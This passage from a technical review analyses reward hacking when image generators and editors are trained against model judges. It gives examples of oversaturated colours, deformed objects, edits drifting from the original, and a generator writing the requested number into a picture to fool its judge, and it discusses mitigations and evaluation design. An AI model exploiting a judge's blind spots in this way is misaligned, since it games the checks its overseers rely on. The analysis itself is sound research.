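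The evidence is example images and reward curves, and *UniWorld-V2* does not report how many edits drifted. The paper is also inconsistent about the 7-billion-parameter judge. It describes this judge as reducing the problem in one paragraph, but in the next it groups the judge with the 3-billion-parameter one among the smaller models that suffer from reward hacking.

### Garish colours and deformed objects

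Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that creates pictures from text, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They used four rewards:

- HPS, which predicts human preferences between images;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present;
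- ORM, a fine-tuned multimodal language model that judges whether the picture matches the text;
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Training ran for about 3,000 steps, and scores that were not part of the reward were also tracked. Each reward mainly improved scores of its own kind. The detector and ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, but these scored lower for visual appeal. HPS produced striking colours and vivid backgrounds, but the pictures matched the text less well, and its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Combining HPS with the detector gave more even progress, but the pictures stayed oversaturated.

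Deformed objects appeared with all four rewards. The examples include bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

GPT-4o's ratings on the WISE benchmark are more mixed. Training with HPS as the reward raised the larger model's aesthetic score from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered its realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and its consistency with the text from 0.434 to 0.416. All three scores rose for the smaller model, with realism going from 0.355 to 0.452. The larger model is therefore the clearer case of hacking in the strict sense. A weak model may have so much to learn that even a flawed reward improves it overall.

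### What the rewards overlook

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to find out why no reward prevented the deformities. Both images in a pair came from the same text, but only one had visible flaws.

| Reward | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
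| ImageReward (human preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |

With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so HPS did no better than chance. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA rated the flawed image higher about 60% of the time, which is unlikely to be chance. Training on such a reward can push a policy towards deformities.

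The detector and ORM mostly gave both images the same score. This is enough to let flaws spread, because a distorted racket doesn't lower the policy's reward if the detector still recognises it as a racket.

UnifiedReward also often gave both items in a pair the same score, but when the scores differed, it was right on 86 of 110 pairs (78%). It may therefore detect flaws that its scores don't show, and a finer readout might reveal some of them.

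Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *The Image as Its Own Reward* that PickScore, another common reward that models human preferences, favours oversaturated colours, as HPS does. They also found that existing rewards give low scores to many high-quality pictures, so a policy's pictures can score higher than good ones while looking worse.

### Writing the answer into the picture

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black et al., 2023) reports an early case of hacking with a multimodal language model as the judge. LLaVA was used to reward an image generator for drawing a requested number of animals, but the generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture instead. One picture showed eight turtles below a garbled "six".

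Words written in a picture can influence the judge more than what the picture shows. In Edit-R1, an editor asked to make a blue car red could in principle write "red" on it instead, and the method's text-editing tasks train that skill. Newer judges count and read better than LLaVA, which is weak by current standards. Better reading could make them harder to fool with a garbled number but easier to influence with a clear one. Edit-R1's human study does not settle this, because it used finished edits rather than edits from a policy that had learned to influence the judge.

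### Loss of diversity

A policy that finds one type of image with a high score may produce little else. He et al. measured diversity by generating several images from the same text, computing each image's features with the vision model DINOv3, and averaging the distances between those features. In a test with DiffusionNFT, the algorithm used in Edit-R1, and the object reward, diversity fell from 21.84 to 11.78 after 400 steps.

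Some loss of diversity is desirable in an image editor. Twelve edits of one street photograph should all show the same street, and good ones will look much alike. But when all 12 share a flaw, the group contains no edit without it for the update to reinforce. Training is then unlikely to remove the flaw, even if the judge would score a clean edit higher.

### Larger judges and the variance of their scores

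In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested judges of five sizes in text-to-image training. The judge compares a new picture with a reference picture, and the reward is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the new one is better. This reward is computed from logits, but it isn't training-free, because they fine-tuned the judge on comparisons. They trained two generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0, and people checked whether the pictures contained the key elements of the prompt.

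| Judge | Accuracy on unfamiliar preference data | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Because people rated the results, this is good evidence that larger judges help. Increasing the judge from 2 to 26 billion parameters added 9.5 points for Seedream but only 1.2 for FLUX. Edit-R1's benchmark scores also rose slightly with a larger judge.

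Both teams use the variance of the rewards to explain the improvement. Wu and colleagues found that the variance faded early with small judges but stayed high with the largest. Li and colleagues saw it collapse quickly with judges of 3 and 7 billion parameters but persist with one of 32 billion. They conclude that low variance means the policy has stopped exploring and has settled on images that exploit the judge.

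A policy that has learned its task would produce the same curve, as these three cases show:

| What the editor does | Mean reward | Variance | Human opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolours cars correctly every time | High | Low | Good |
| Gives every car a flaw that the judge overrates | High | Low | Bad |
| Exploits the judge on half of the instructions and fails on the rest | Medium | High | Bad |

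The first two can't be told apart by their rewards, and the third is a hacked policy with high variance. *UniWorld-V2* uses both interpretations. Its filter treats high, nearly equal scores within a group as a sign that the instruction is easy, while its analysis of judge size treats collapsing variance as hacking. SuperFlow, a method that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, also assumes that texts whose rewards vary little are simple, and makes fewer images for them.

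How the teams measure variance adds another difficulty. Wu and colleagues compute it over a window of 1,000 training steps, which mixes different texts. The total variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid g)\big]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_g\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid g]\big)}_{\text{between groups}}$$

where $g$ is a group of images made for the same input. If every image scores 0.9 for one text and 0.3 for another, the overall standard deviation is 0.3, although the images within each group have identical scores. High total variance therefore doesn't show that the policy still tries different solutions to the same task.

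A judge's leniency also limits the variance of its scores. For scores between 0 and 1, a mean of 0.97 limits the variance to about 0.029, whereas a mean of 0.7 allows up to 0.21. A strict judge may therefore show more variance than a lenient one on the same images. A fair comparison would have every judge score the same images from each stage of training.

The variance curves don't establish that larger judges are harder to exploit, although this may well be true. The largest judges were also more accurate, which could explain the better results without any difference in exploration. A larger judge also takes more computation per image and still has blind spots. Scaling does not remove the weakness on images unlike the training data, as He et al. point out.

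### A penalty for leaving the starting model

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[\tilde{R}(x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\tilde{R}$ is the judge's reward, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. He and colleagues use a known result about the best policy $p^*$ for this objective. For two images $a$ and $b$ whose rewards differ by $\Delta = \tilde{R}(a) - \tilde{R}(b)$,

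$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = e^{\Delta/\beta} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

Suppose a shiny car and a matte one are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the judge scores the shiny one 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy generates the shiny car 2.7 times as often as the matte one. With $\beta = 0.04$ the factor is 12, and with $\beta = 0.01$ it is about 22,000. The penalty limits the effect of the error without correcting it, and it equally limits the effect of a real improvement worth 0.1.

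He and colleagues tested the penalty with DiffusionNFT and the object reward. The last row of the table shows their own method.

| Training | Steps | Reward | HPSv3 | Aesthetic Score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 4.23 | 11.78 |
| Penalty, $\beta = 0.04$ | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 4.87 | 13.87 |
| Penalty, $\beta = 0.04$ | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 4.55 | 13.70 |
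| GARDO, $\beta = 0.04$ | 400 | 0.95 | 12.17 | 5.23 | 14.57 |

After 400 steps, the penalty had prevented the fall in HPSv3, but the reward had risen less than a third as much as it had without the penalty. By step 1,200, the reward had nearly caught up, but HPSv3 and Aesthetic Score had both fallen since step 400. The penalty seems to have delayed part of the damage. In Mao and colleagues' tests, adding a penalty cut the final PickScore from 22.82 to 21.84, barely above the 21.70 before training.

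Edit-R1's published settings include a KL penalty with a weight of 0.0001. This weight isn't directly comparable with the values of $\beta$ above, because its effect depends on the scale of the rest of the loss. If Li and colleagues used the same weight with the 3-billion-parameter judge, it did not prevent the drift.

Keeping an image editor too close to its starting model has another drawback. If the starting model often returns the original picture unchanged, the penalty for moving away from it also makes this fault harder to correct.

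### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, applies the penalty to only about 10% of the images. It selects those that the reward ranks much higher than other reward models do. For each image, it computes

$$U(x) = w\big(\tilde{R}(x)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K} w\big(\hat{R}_n(x)\big)$$

where $w$ is the share of the batch that the image beats on a given score and $\hat{R}_1$ to $\hat{R}_K$ are the other models. They used two, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on these two, $U$ is 0.95 − 0.25, or 0.70, and the image probably receives the penalty.

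The method also replaces the reference model with the current policy at least every 100 steps, so that the penalty does not hold back later progress. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which favours high-scoring images that differ from the rest.

With DiffusionNFT, GARDO matched the reward of unrestricted training and had the highest HPSv3 score in the table, but its diversity was a third lower than before training. With GRPO and the object reward, GARDO reached a higher reward than a weak uniform penalty (0.95 versus 0.81) but a lower HPSv3 score (9.27 versus 10.17). Its HPSv3 score was also slightly below the starting value.

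The tests also favour GARDO somewhat, because it uses Aesthetic Score and ImageReward to choose which images to penalise, yet He et al. list both among the measures that training had not seen. HPSv3 is a fairer measure.

GARDO can only catch errors that the other models don't share. In Hong and colleagues' test, Aesthetic Score preferred the flawed image in 118 of 202 pairs, so it would often fail to flag a deformed object. Neither of the two models compares a picture with its original, so they could not detect drift in an editor. Edit-R1 would need a different check, perhaps one that measures changes outside the edited area. Resetting the reference model adds another risk, because small harmful changes can accumulate in the reference with each reset.

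### A detector for visible flaws

Hong and colleagues added a reward, ArtifactReward, for a flaw that the other rewards had missed: unrealistic artifacts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is asked whether a picture contains such artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The judge's weights are fixed, but its prompt came from an automatic search using about 200 labelled images. In each round, a language model analyses the judge's mistakes under the current prompt and rewrites the prompt, and the program keeps the versions with the best results. The final prompt lists things to check, such as lighting, object placement and blending, and tells the judge to ignore deliberately surreal elements.

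The detector preferred the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied on 2. This 80% accuracy may be optimistic if the search used some of the same images. The training results on WISE are better evidence, because GPT-4o rated the pictures. These are the results for the larger Janus-Pro model, which scored 0.547 for realism and 0.553 for aesthetics before training:

| Reward | Realism | Realism with detector | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with detector |
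|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |

Realism rose in every row, most of all with HPS. Aesthetic scores fell in three of the four rows, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, part of the earlier gain in aesthetic scores came from GPT-4o giving higher scores to the same bright colours that HPS rewards, so GPT-4o is a less independent rater than it seems.

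The detector covers one type of error that people had already identified. It would not flag a flawless street that replaced the original one, and with enough training a policy could learn to exploit the detector as well.

### Rewards that change during training

The judge's fixed weights give a policy unlimited time to find its errors. Mao and colleagues therefore update the reward model during training. The generator tries to earn a high reward, while the reward model learns to score reference pictures $x_r$ above generated ones $x_g$ by minimising

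$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(x_r)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - R(x_g)\big)\big]$$

With PickScore as the reward model, the method updates it only when the generated pictures score higher on average than the reference pictures, which is taken as a sign of hacking. In a test on Stable Diffusion 3, 12 people compared results for 100 prompts per reward. They preferred the method's image quality to that of ordinary training with PickScore in 70% of comparisons, although the final PickScores were 22.78 and 22.82. Two policies can thus earn almost the same reward with pictures that people rate differently in quality.

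In another test, which trained for correct lettering, raters preferred the new method's aesthetics 85.3% of the time. But a lettering checker can't learn from reference pictures in this way, so the researchers added a second reward for similarity to the references. The result is less relevant here because it supports combining rewards rather than updating them.

Some bias remained after the updates. Training with PickScore still tended to reduce image quality compared with the original model, and Mao and colleagues then built a reward from the vision model DINO instead.

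The method also lacks two advantages of Edit-R1, because its reward model needs training and good reference images, here eight per text from the generator Qwen-Image. Part of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger generator. Using the method for an image-editing model would require finished edits as references, which Edit-R1 was designed to do without.

### Combining criteria by geometric mean

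Drift often pays off because attractive pictures can make up for changes that nobody asked for. Suppose a judge scores three criteria from 1 to 5: following the instruction, preserving the rest of the picture, and visual quality. A drifted edit gets 5, 1 and 5, and a plain but faithful edit gets 3.5 for each. An ordinary average puts the drifted edit ahead, at 3.67 against 3.5. The geometric mean gives it only

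$$(5 \times 1 \times 5)^{1/3} \approx 2.92$$

and puts the faithful edit first. It also rewards improvement where it is most needed. With $D$ criteria, raising criterion $d$ by a small amount changes the combined score $R$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial r_d} = \frac{R}{D\,r_d}$$

so an extra tenth of a point on the drifted edit's weakest criterion is worth five times as much as on either of the others.

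This sensitivity is a weakness when the judge is unreliable on the lowest-scoring criterion. If it gives the drifted edit a 2 for preservation instead of a 1, the geometric mean rises to 3.68 and the wrong edit ranks first again. Luo and colleagues found that untrained judges were weakest on preservation.

Miao and colleagues' EVR, which combines five aspects by geometric mean, did better in training than a logit score. But EVR also had the judge write and check several assessments, so the gain can't be credited to the geometric mean alone.

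### Are logit scores easier to exploit?

Li and colleagues compared logit and sampled scores only on how well they agreed with human judgments of finished edits. None of the experiments above trained the same policy against the same judge with each readout and measured the resulting hacking, so we can only argue indirectly about whether the choice of readout affects it.

Without reasoning and at a temperature of 1, sampled scores average out to the logit score, so both contain the same bias. However, the bias can affect an update more strongly with logit scores. In the earlier example of 12 equally good red cars, an extra 0.01 for shine gave the six shiny ones an advantage of +1 when logit scores were divided by the group's own standard deviation. A sampled score for an edit like image A has a standard deviation of about 0.13 after rescaling, which is much larger than the bias, so the average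 advantage of a shiny car is only about 0.04.

The random draws would weaken a real difference of 0.01 just as much. But they matter most when the scores in a group are close together. This often happens late in training, when the remaining differences are more likely to be bias, so logit scores could speed up reward hacking at that stage. The effect may be small in practice, because Edit-R1's filter removes many of these groups and using a global standard deviation would reduce the influence of the rest.

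If a judge's coarse scores give a clean picture and a deformed one the same rating, the policy receives no penalty for the deformity. A logit score may still separate the two, as ArtifactReward usually did.

How the policy learns from the score may matter more than the readout. A probability changes smoothly with the picture, so a training program can compute its gradient, which shows how small changes to the pixels would raise it, and pass that to the generator. A sampled rating does not allow this directly. Wu and colleagues trained this way, and Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that direct access to gradients makes reward hacking easier. DiffusionNFT uses only the finished scores, so Edit-R1's training can expose the judge's errors only by trial and error.

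The nearest published comparison, by Wu and colleagues, compared the probability of "yes" with a number from an extra output layer trained for scoring, but did not include sampled scores. With 8-billion-parameter judges that each scored one picture at a time, FLUX.1-dev reached 71.6 with the probability and 70.8 with the extra layer. With 2-billion-parameter judges, the probability also kept more variance during training. Wu and colleagues interpret this as resistance to hacking, although variance alone is not enough to establish that.

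## Checking whether the trained model improved

A rising reward alone doesn't show that the pictures improved, so Li and colleagues also tested their editing models on two public benchmarks and asked people to compare the results.

### Scores on ImgEdit and GEdit-Bench

ImgEdit covers nine kinds of edit, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rates each result from 1 to 5. In the table, "FLUX" is FLUX.1 Kontext [Dev] and "Qwen" is Qwen-Image-Edit [2509].

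| Task | FLUX before | FLUX after | Change | Qwen before | Qwen after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 4.12 | 4.19 | +0.07 | 4.32 | 4.34 | +0.02 |
| Adjust | 3.80 | 4.20 | +0.40 | 4.36 | 4.40 | +0.04 |
| Extract | 2.04 | 2.43 | +0.39 | 4.04 | 4.37 | +0.33 |
| Replace | 4.22 | 4.32 | +0.10 | 4.64 | 4.62 | −0.02 |
| Remove | 3.09 | 3.91 | +0.82 | 4.52 | 4.65 | +0.13 |
| Background | 3.97 | 4.08 | +0.11 | 4.37 | 4.31 | −0.06 |
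| Style | 4.51 | 4.68 | +0.17 | 4.84 | 4.89 | +0.05 |
| Hybrid | 3.35 | 3.72 | +0.37 | 3.39 | 3.90 | +0.51 |
| Action | 4.25 | 4.63 | +0.38 | 4.71 | 4.80 | +0.09 |
| Overall | 3.71 | 4.02 | +0.31 | 4.35 | 4.48 | +0.13 |

FLUX improved on every task, and removing objects accounts for 29% of its total gain. More than three quarters of Qwen's gain comes from just two tasks, extracting objects and hybrid edits (which combine several changes). On the other seven, it gained only 0.04 on average.

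The training data included every ImgEdit task except adding objects and changing the style. FLUX gained an average of 0.12 on these two tasks and 0.37 on the rest, while Qwen gained 0.04 and 0.15. Training may explain the larger gains, but both editors were already good at the two untrained tasks, which left less room for improvement.

The team used ImgEdit's object annotations to prepare the LAION pictures, so ImgEdit is not fully separate from the training data. GEdit-Bench, which Li and colleagues describe as out-of-domain, is therefore the better test. It scores how well an edit follows the instruction and how good the picture looks, each out of 10.

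| Editor | Following the instruction | Image quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before | 6.52 | 7.38 | 6.00 |
| FLUX after | 7.28 | 7.49 | 6.74 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [Pro] | 7.02 | 7.60 | 6.56 |
| Qwen before | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 |
| Qwen after | 8.36 | 7.87 | 7.76 |

Almost all of the improvement is in following instructions. For FLUX, that score rose by 0.76 and image quality by 0.11; for Qwen, the gains were 0.21 and 0.01. (The paper's introduction gives Qwen's final overall score as 7.79 instead of 7.76.)

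The overall score also suggests that fewer edits failed outright. It is the geometric mean of the other two scores, apparently computed for each edit and then averaged, so an edit that ignores the instruction can get 0 even if it looks good. The geometric mean of FLUX's average scores in the table rose by only 0.45, from 6.94 to 7.38, but its overall score rose by 0.74, so the two scores of individual edits also became more balanced.

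Under the assumptions used earlier for the filter, the standard error of a gain on GEdit-Bench is about 0.06, so the gains of 0.74 and 0.22 are too large to be explained by which edits the benchmark happens to contain. This calculation does not account for variation between training runs or errors by the measuring judge.

The third editor, UniWorld-V2, scored highest in the team's comparisons, with 4.49 on ImgEdit and 7.83 on GEdit-Bench. But the paper gives no scores for it before training, so these results don't show how much Edit-R1 contributed.

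### Results with rival rewards

Guo and colleagues, whose FLUX results appeared earlier, also trained a Qwen editor. The table compares their gains on GEdit-Bench with those from the logit score:

| Reward | Editor | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit score, untrained judge | FLUX | 6.00 | 6.74 | 0.74 |
| Written score, trained 7-billion-parameter verifier | FLUX | 5.77 | 6.24 | 0.47 |
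| Written score, untrained Seed-1.5-VL | FLUX | 5.77 | 6.03 | 0.26 |
| Logit score, untrained judge | Qwen | 7.54 | 7.76 | 0.22 |
| Written score, trained 7-billion-parameter verifier | Qwen | 7.45 | 7.50 | 0.05 |

The logit score has the larger gain with both editors, but the two papers differ in more than the reward. Guo and colleagues also used Flow-GRPO instead of DiffusionNFT and trained on different data. The two teams' starting scores for FLUX differ by 0.23, which is about as much as Qwen gained with the logit score. With gains of this size, comparing the papers can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the other differences.

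FLUX lost image quality when trained with Seed-1.5-VL but not when trained with the logit score, so rewards from an untrained judge don't necessarily reduce image quality.

### When two judges share an error

Edit-R1 used a multimodal language model to supply the reward and another, GPT-4.1, to score the results on ImgEdit. GPT-4.1 is also the usual judge on GEdit-Bench. The training judge was presumably a Qwen2.5-VL model, since that family includes the three sizes the team tested. The training and benchmark judges therefore come from different developers, but they may still make the same mistakes.

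Suppose that training raises true quality by $\Delta q$ and also adds a feature, such as shine, that the training judge overrates by $\Delta d$. If the measuring judge shares a fraction $\lambda$ of this error, it reports a gain of

$$\Delta s = \Delta q + \lambda\,\Delta d$$

With a real gain of 0.1, an error of 0.4 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the benchmark shows a gain of 0.3, three times the real one. If quality didn't change, the benchmark would still show a gain of 0.2, and both judges' scores would rise even though people could see no improvement.

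Studies of text judges suggest that $\lambda$ is often well above zero. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), three leading judges from different providers were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

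As with the pooled text judges discussed earlier, adding more judges helps little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine, which is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the roughly 1,000 items, while independence would predict less than one such item. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that disagreement between judges can expose their individual errors but not an error that they all make.

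A judge may also be too generous to a model that makes the same mistakes it does. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this when judges graded other models' answers, especially when the judge and the model came from the same provider or family. This could matter for the Qwen editor, which uses Qwen2.5-VL to read its instructions. If the editor and a Qwen judge both take "the car on the left" to mean the same wrong car, an edit to that car may score well.

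Huang, Song and Chen (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* They tested five judges of image edits: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-plus, and GPT-4o with an established set of scoring instructions. They used 1,196 edits and 13 cues that should not affect the score, such as a watermark, a change in brightness or a false claim that most evaluators liked the edit. Validating models and human annotators checked whether the visual cues left the requested edit intact.

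The false majority opinion raised all five judges' ratings for instruction, editing quality and preservation of details. A sticker covering at most 4% of the picture changed every judge's ratings more than a watermark or a change in brightness did. The sticker's effect is weaker evidence of bias, because a judge could reasonably count the sticker as damage to the rest of the picture. Raising the colour saturation never changed the ratings by more than the judges' own noise, so these judges may be harder to mislead with garish colours than the preference models in the previous section.

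People and model judges can also disagree about what is wrong with an edit. *ImageEdit-R1* (2026), which describes another method with a similar name, compared a model's scores with those of three people on 100 edits. The correlation was 0.66 for fulfilling the instruction, 0.59 for preservation and 0.43 for quality. The model's scores were higher than people's for fulfilment (3.43 against 2.84 out of 4) and lower for preservation (2.26 against 2.73 out of 3). If GPT-4.1 has similar weaknesses, the small gains in image quality on GEdit-Bench are the least certain part of the result.

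### The user study

Li and colleagues asked people to compare each trained editor with its untrained version and with a more powerful official model. Participants chose which result followed the instruction best and which had the best image quality. They preferred the trained FLUX editor to the untrained version on every criterion. They also preferred it overall to the official Pro model because it followed instructions better, although the Pro model's image quality was slightly better.

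This pattern matches the GEdit-Bench scores, where the trained editor leads the Pro model by 0.26 on following instructions and trails it by 0.11 on image quality. This agreement is the best evidence that GPT-4.1's scores reflect something people care about, at least for FLUX.

The description of the study leaves out much of what a reader needs to judge its strength. It does not state how many people took part, how many edits they compared, how the team selected them, whether participants knew which editor had made which picture, or whether the order was random. The text discusses the FLUX results much more fully than the Qwen results and gives no margins of error. With 100 independent comparisons, for example, the standard error of a preference share is about 5 percentage points, so a result of 55% to 45% could easily be due to chance.

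Guo and colleagues also report a human comparison, in which FLUX trained with their verifier scored +23.2 against the original on a good/same/bad scale. Such a score is normally the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The result supports reinforcement learning with a judge in general, but not the logit score, which they did not use.

### The multi-reference experiments

The July 2026 experiments by Miao and colleagues on combining several pictures also tested the logit score as a reward. These are Qwen3.5-plus's ratings for each aspect of the edits:

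| Training | Object matches | Scene matches | Harmony | Instruction | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.35 | 4.62 | 2.22 | 3.27 | 4.18 | 0.56 |
| Logit score | 4.02 | 4.55 | 2.54 | 3.83 | 4.23 | 0.65 |
| Written reasoning, no check | 4.11 | 4.57 | 2.52 | 3.93 | 4.18 | 0.66 |
| Written reasoning with a check (EVR) | 4.36 | 4.51 | 2.63 | 3.98 | 4.15 | 0.68 |

This replication is useful because a different team got a clear gain from the logit score on a new task. As on GEdit-Bench, the editor improved far more at following instructions than at making good-looking pictures. The logit score also came within 0.01 of unchecked reasoning, which probably took far more computation.

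However, the measurement is more circular than in Edit-R1, because Qwen3.5-plus belongs to the same family as the Qwen3-VL judge that supplied these rewards. Miao and colleagues also ran a user study with 12 expert evaluators and 6,768 responses. Their own method won 65.0% of comparisons with the untrained editor, nearly six times as many as it lost. But the study left out the editor trained with the logit score, so it doesn't show whether people would notice that editor's gain.

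One of their failed runs shows why a single measure can mislead. When the judge assessed all five aspects together, the editor learned to copy the background scene and did almost no editing. Its score for matching the scene rose from 4.37 to 4.86, while its overall score fell from 0.66 to 0.30. Edit-R1's reward also combines everything in one rating, but its editors probably did not learn mainly to copy, because their instruction scores on GEdit-Bench rose.

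### New abilities or fewer failures?

An editor can score higher because it has learned to make new edits or because it succeeds more often at edits it could already make. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) separated these effects for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with Flow-GRPO. That model generated images from text instead of editing them, and its reward came from an object detector, not from logits.

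They used pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ pictures is correct. If $m$ of $n$ pictures for a prompt are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The evaluation used 32 pictures for each of 553 prompts that were not in the training data. The fourth column shows how many pictures the untrained model needs to match one picture from the trained model.

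| Skill | Correct first time, before | Correct first time, after | Untrained pictures needed | Solved within 32, before | Solved within 32, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 84% | 98% | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 10 | 99% | 99% |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 8 | 99% | 100% |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 5 | 96% | 97% |
| Colours of two objects | 37% | 79% | 8 | 90% | 98% |
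| Spatial relations | 16% | 94% | over 128 | 69% | 100% |

For the first four skills, training mostly made existing successes more frequent, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening. But for spatial relations, the untrained model never solved 31 of the prompts in 32 attempts, while the trained model solved them 93% of the time, which they call unlocking.

They explain sharpening by noting that the update can only favour pictures in the group, so it can't reinforce a success that never occurs. If an editor removes a car convincingly in 2% of its attempts, a group of 12 contains no success 78% of the time. Unlocking is possible because all prompts share the same network. If many prompts fail for a common reason, successes on some can correct the failure on the others. In smaller training runs, sharpening came first, and unlocking appeared only after tens of thousands of pictures.

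Choosing the best of several outputs from the untrained model is an alternative to sharpening that needs no further training. With eight pictures and the same detector, it recovered 90% of the gain outside spatial relations, but only 41% on spatial relations. The same comparison would be informative for Edit-R1. If the edit of the car that the judge scores highest among eight from the untrained editor is as good as one edit from the trained editor, training has mainly saved the user seven attempts, which is useful but not a new ability.

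Zhang and Liu measured success with the same detector that had supplied the reward, and no people rated the pictures. In their example of what this measurement can miss, a version trained without the penalty for moving away from the starting model scored 92% instead of 91%, but all its pictures had the same pale background. Zhang and Liu did not test DiffusionNFT, so the balance between sharpening and unlocking could differ in Edit-R1.

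### What a sound test would include

A stronger test of Edit-R1 would have six parts:

1. **A judge from another family.** It scores edits from before and after training, with the same pictures and instructions. If the judge compares pairs, it should see both orders, because swapping the order reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-plus's decisions in the tests by Huang and colleagues. People should also score a few hundred edits from each editor, so that developers can subtract any difference in the judge's average error. Li and colleagues used a judge that was apparently from another family, but they report no such correction.

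2. **A blind human comparison.** People see the original and two edits in random order, without the editors' names. They answer separately about the instruction, the rest of the picture and the image quality, and they may call a tie. About 400 independent comparisons would be enough to tell a 55% preference from an even split. The user study in *UniWorld-V2* covers part of this, but the paper does not state whether it was blind.

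3. **A measure of unchanged regions.** Before any editing, someone marks the area $U$ that should stay the same. For the original $x$ and the edit $y$, a program computes the average difference
$$D = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{p \in U} |x_p - y_p|$$
over the pixels in that area. A copy of the original gets a perfect 0, so $D$ is meaningful only alongside a score for following the instruction. The area should also leave out shadows and reflections that ought to change with the object. This check matters because drift was the main fault with Edit-R1's smallest judge, and *UniGen-1.5* (2025) reports that its own editor remained visually inconsistent after reinforcement learning. Neither Li and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues report such a pixel measure, although the latter had a model rate how well the scene was preserved.

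4. **True quality plotted against reward.** Developers save the editor at regular intervals, and people rate edits from each version. If the reward keeps rising after the human ratings level off or fall, the editor is exploiting the judge, and the curve shows when training should have stopped. *UniWorld-V2* plots the reward and its variance during training, but not human ratings.

5. **Repeated runs.** Each version needs several training runs with different random noise. If final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, five runs of each version give a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference. That is precise enough to confirm Qwen's gain of 0.22 but not the filter's 0.02. Neither paper reports repeated runs.

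6. **A sampled-score control at equal compute.** The same editor trains once with logit scores and once with ratings that the same judge writes, using the same prompt, data and number of images. Without reasoning, both readouts need about one pass per image. A judge that writes reasoning would have to score fewer images to stay within the same budget. Neither paper reports this control. The nearest result is the comparison by Miao and colleagues between the logit score and unchecked reasoning, but they did not match the computation.
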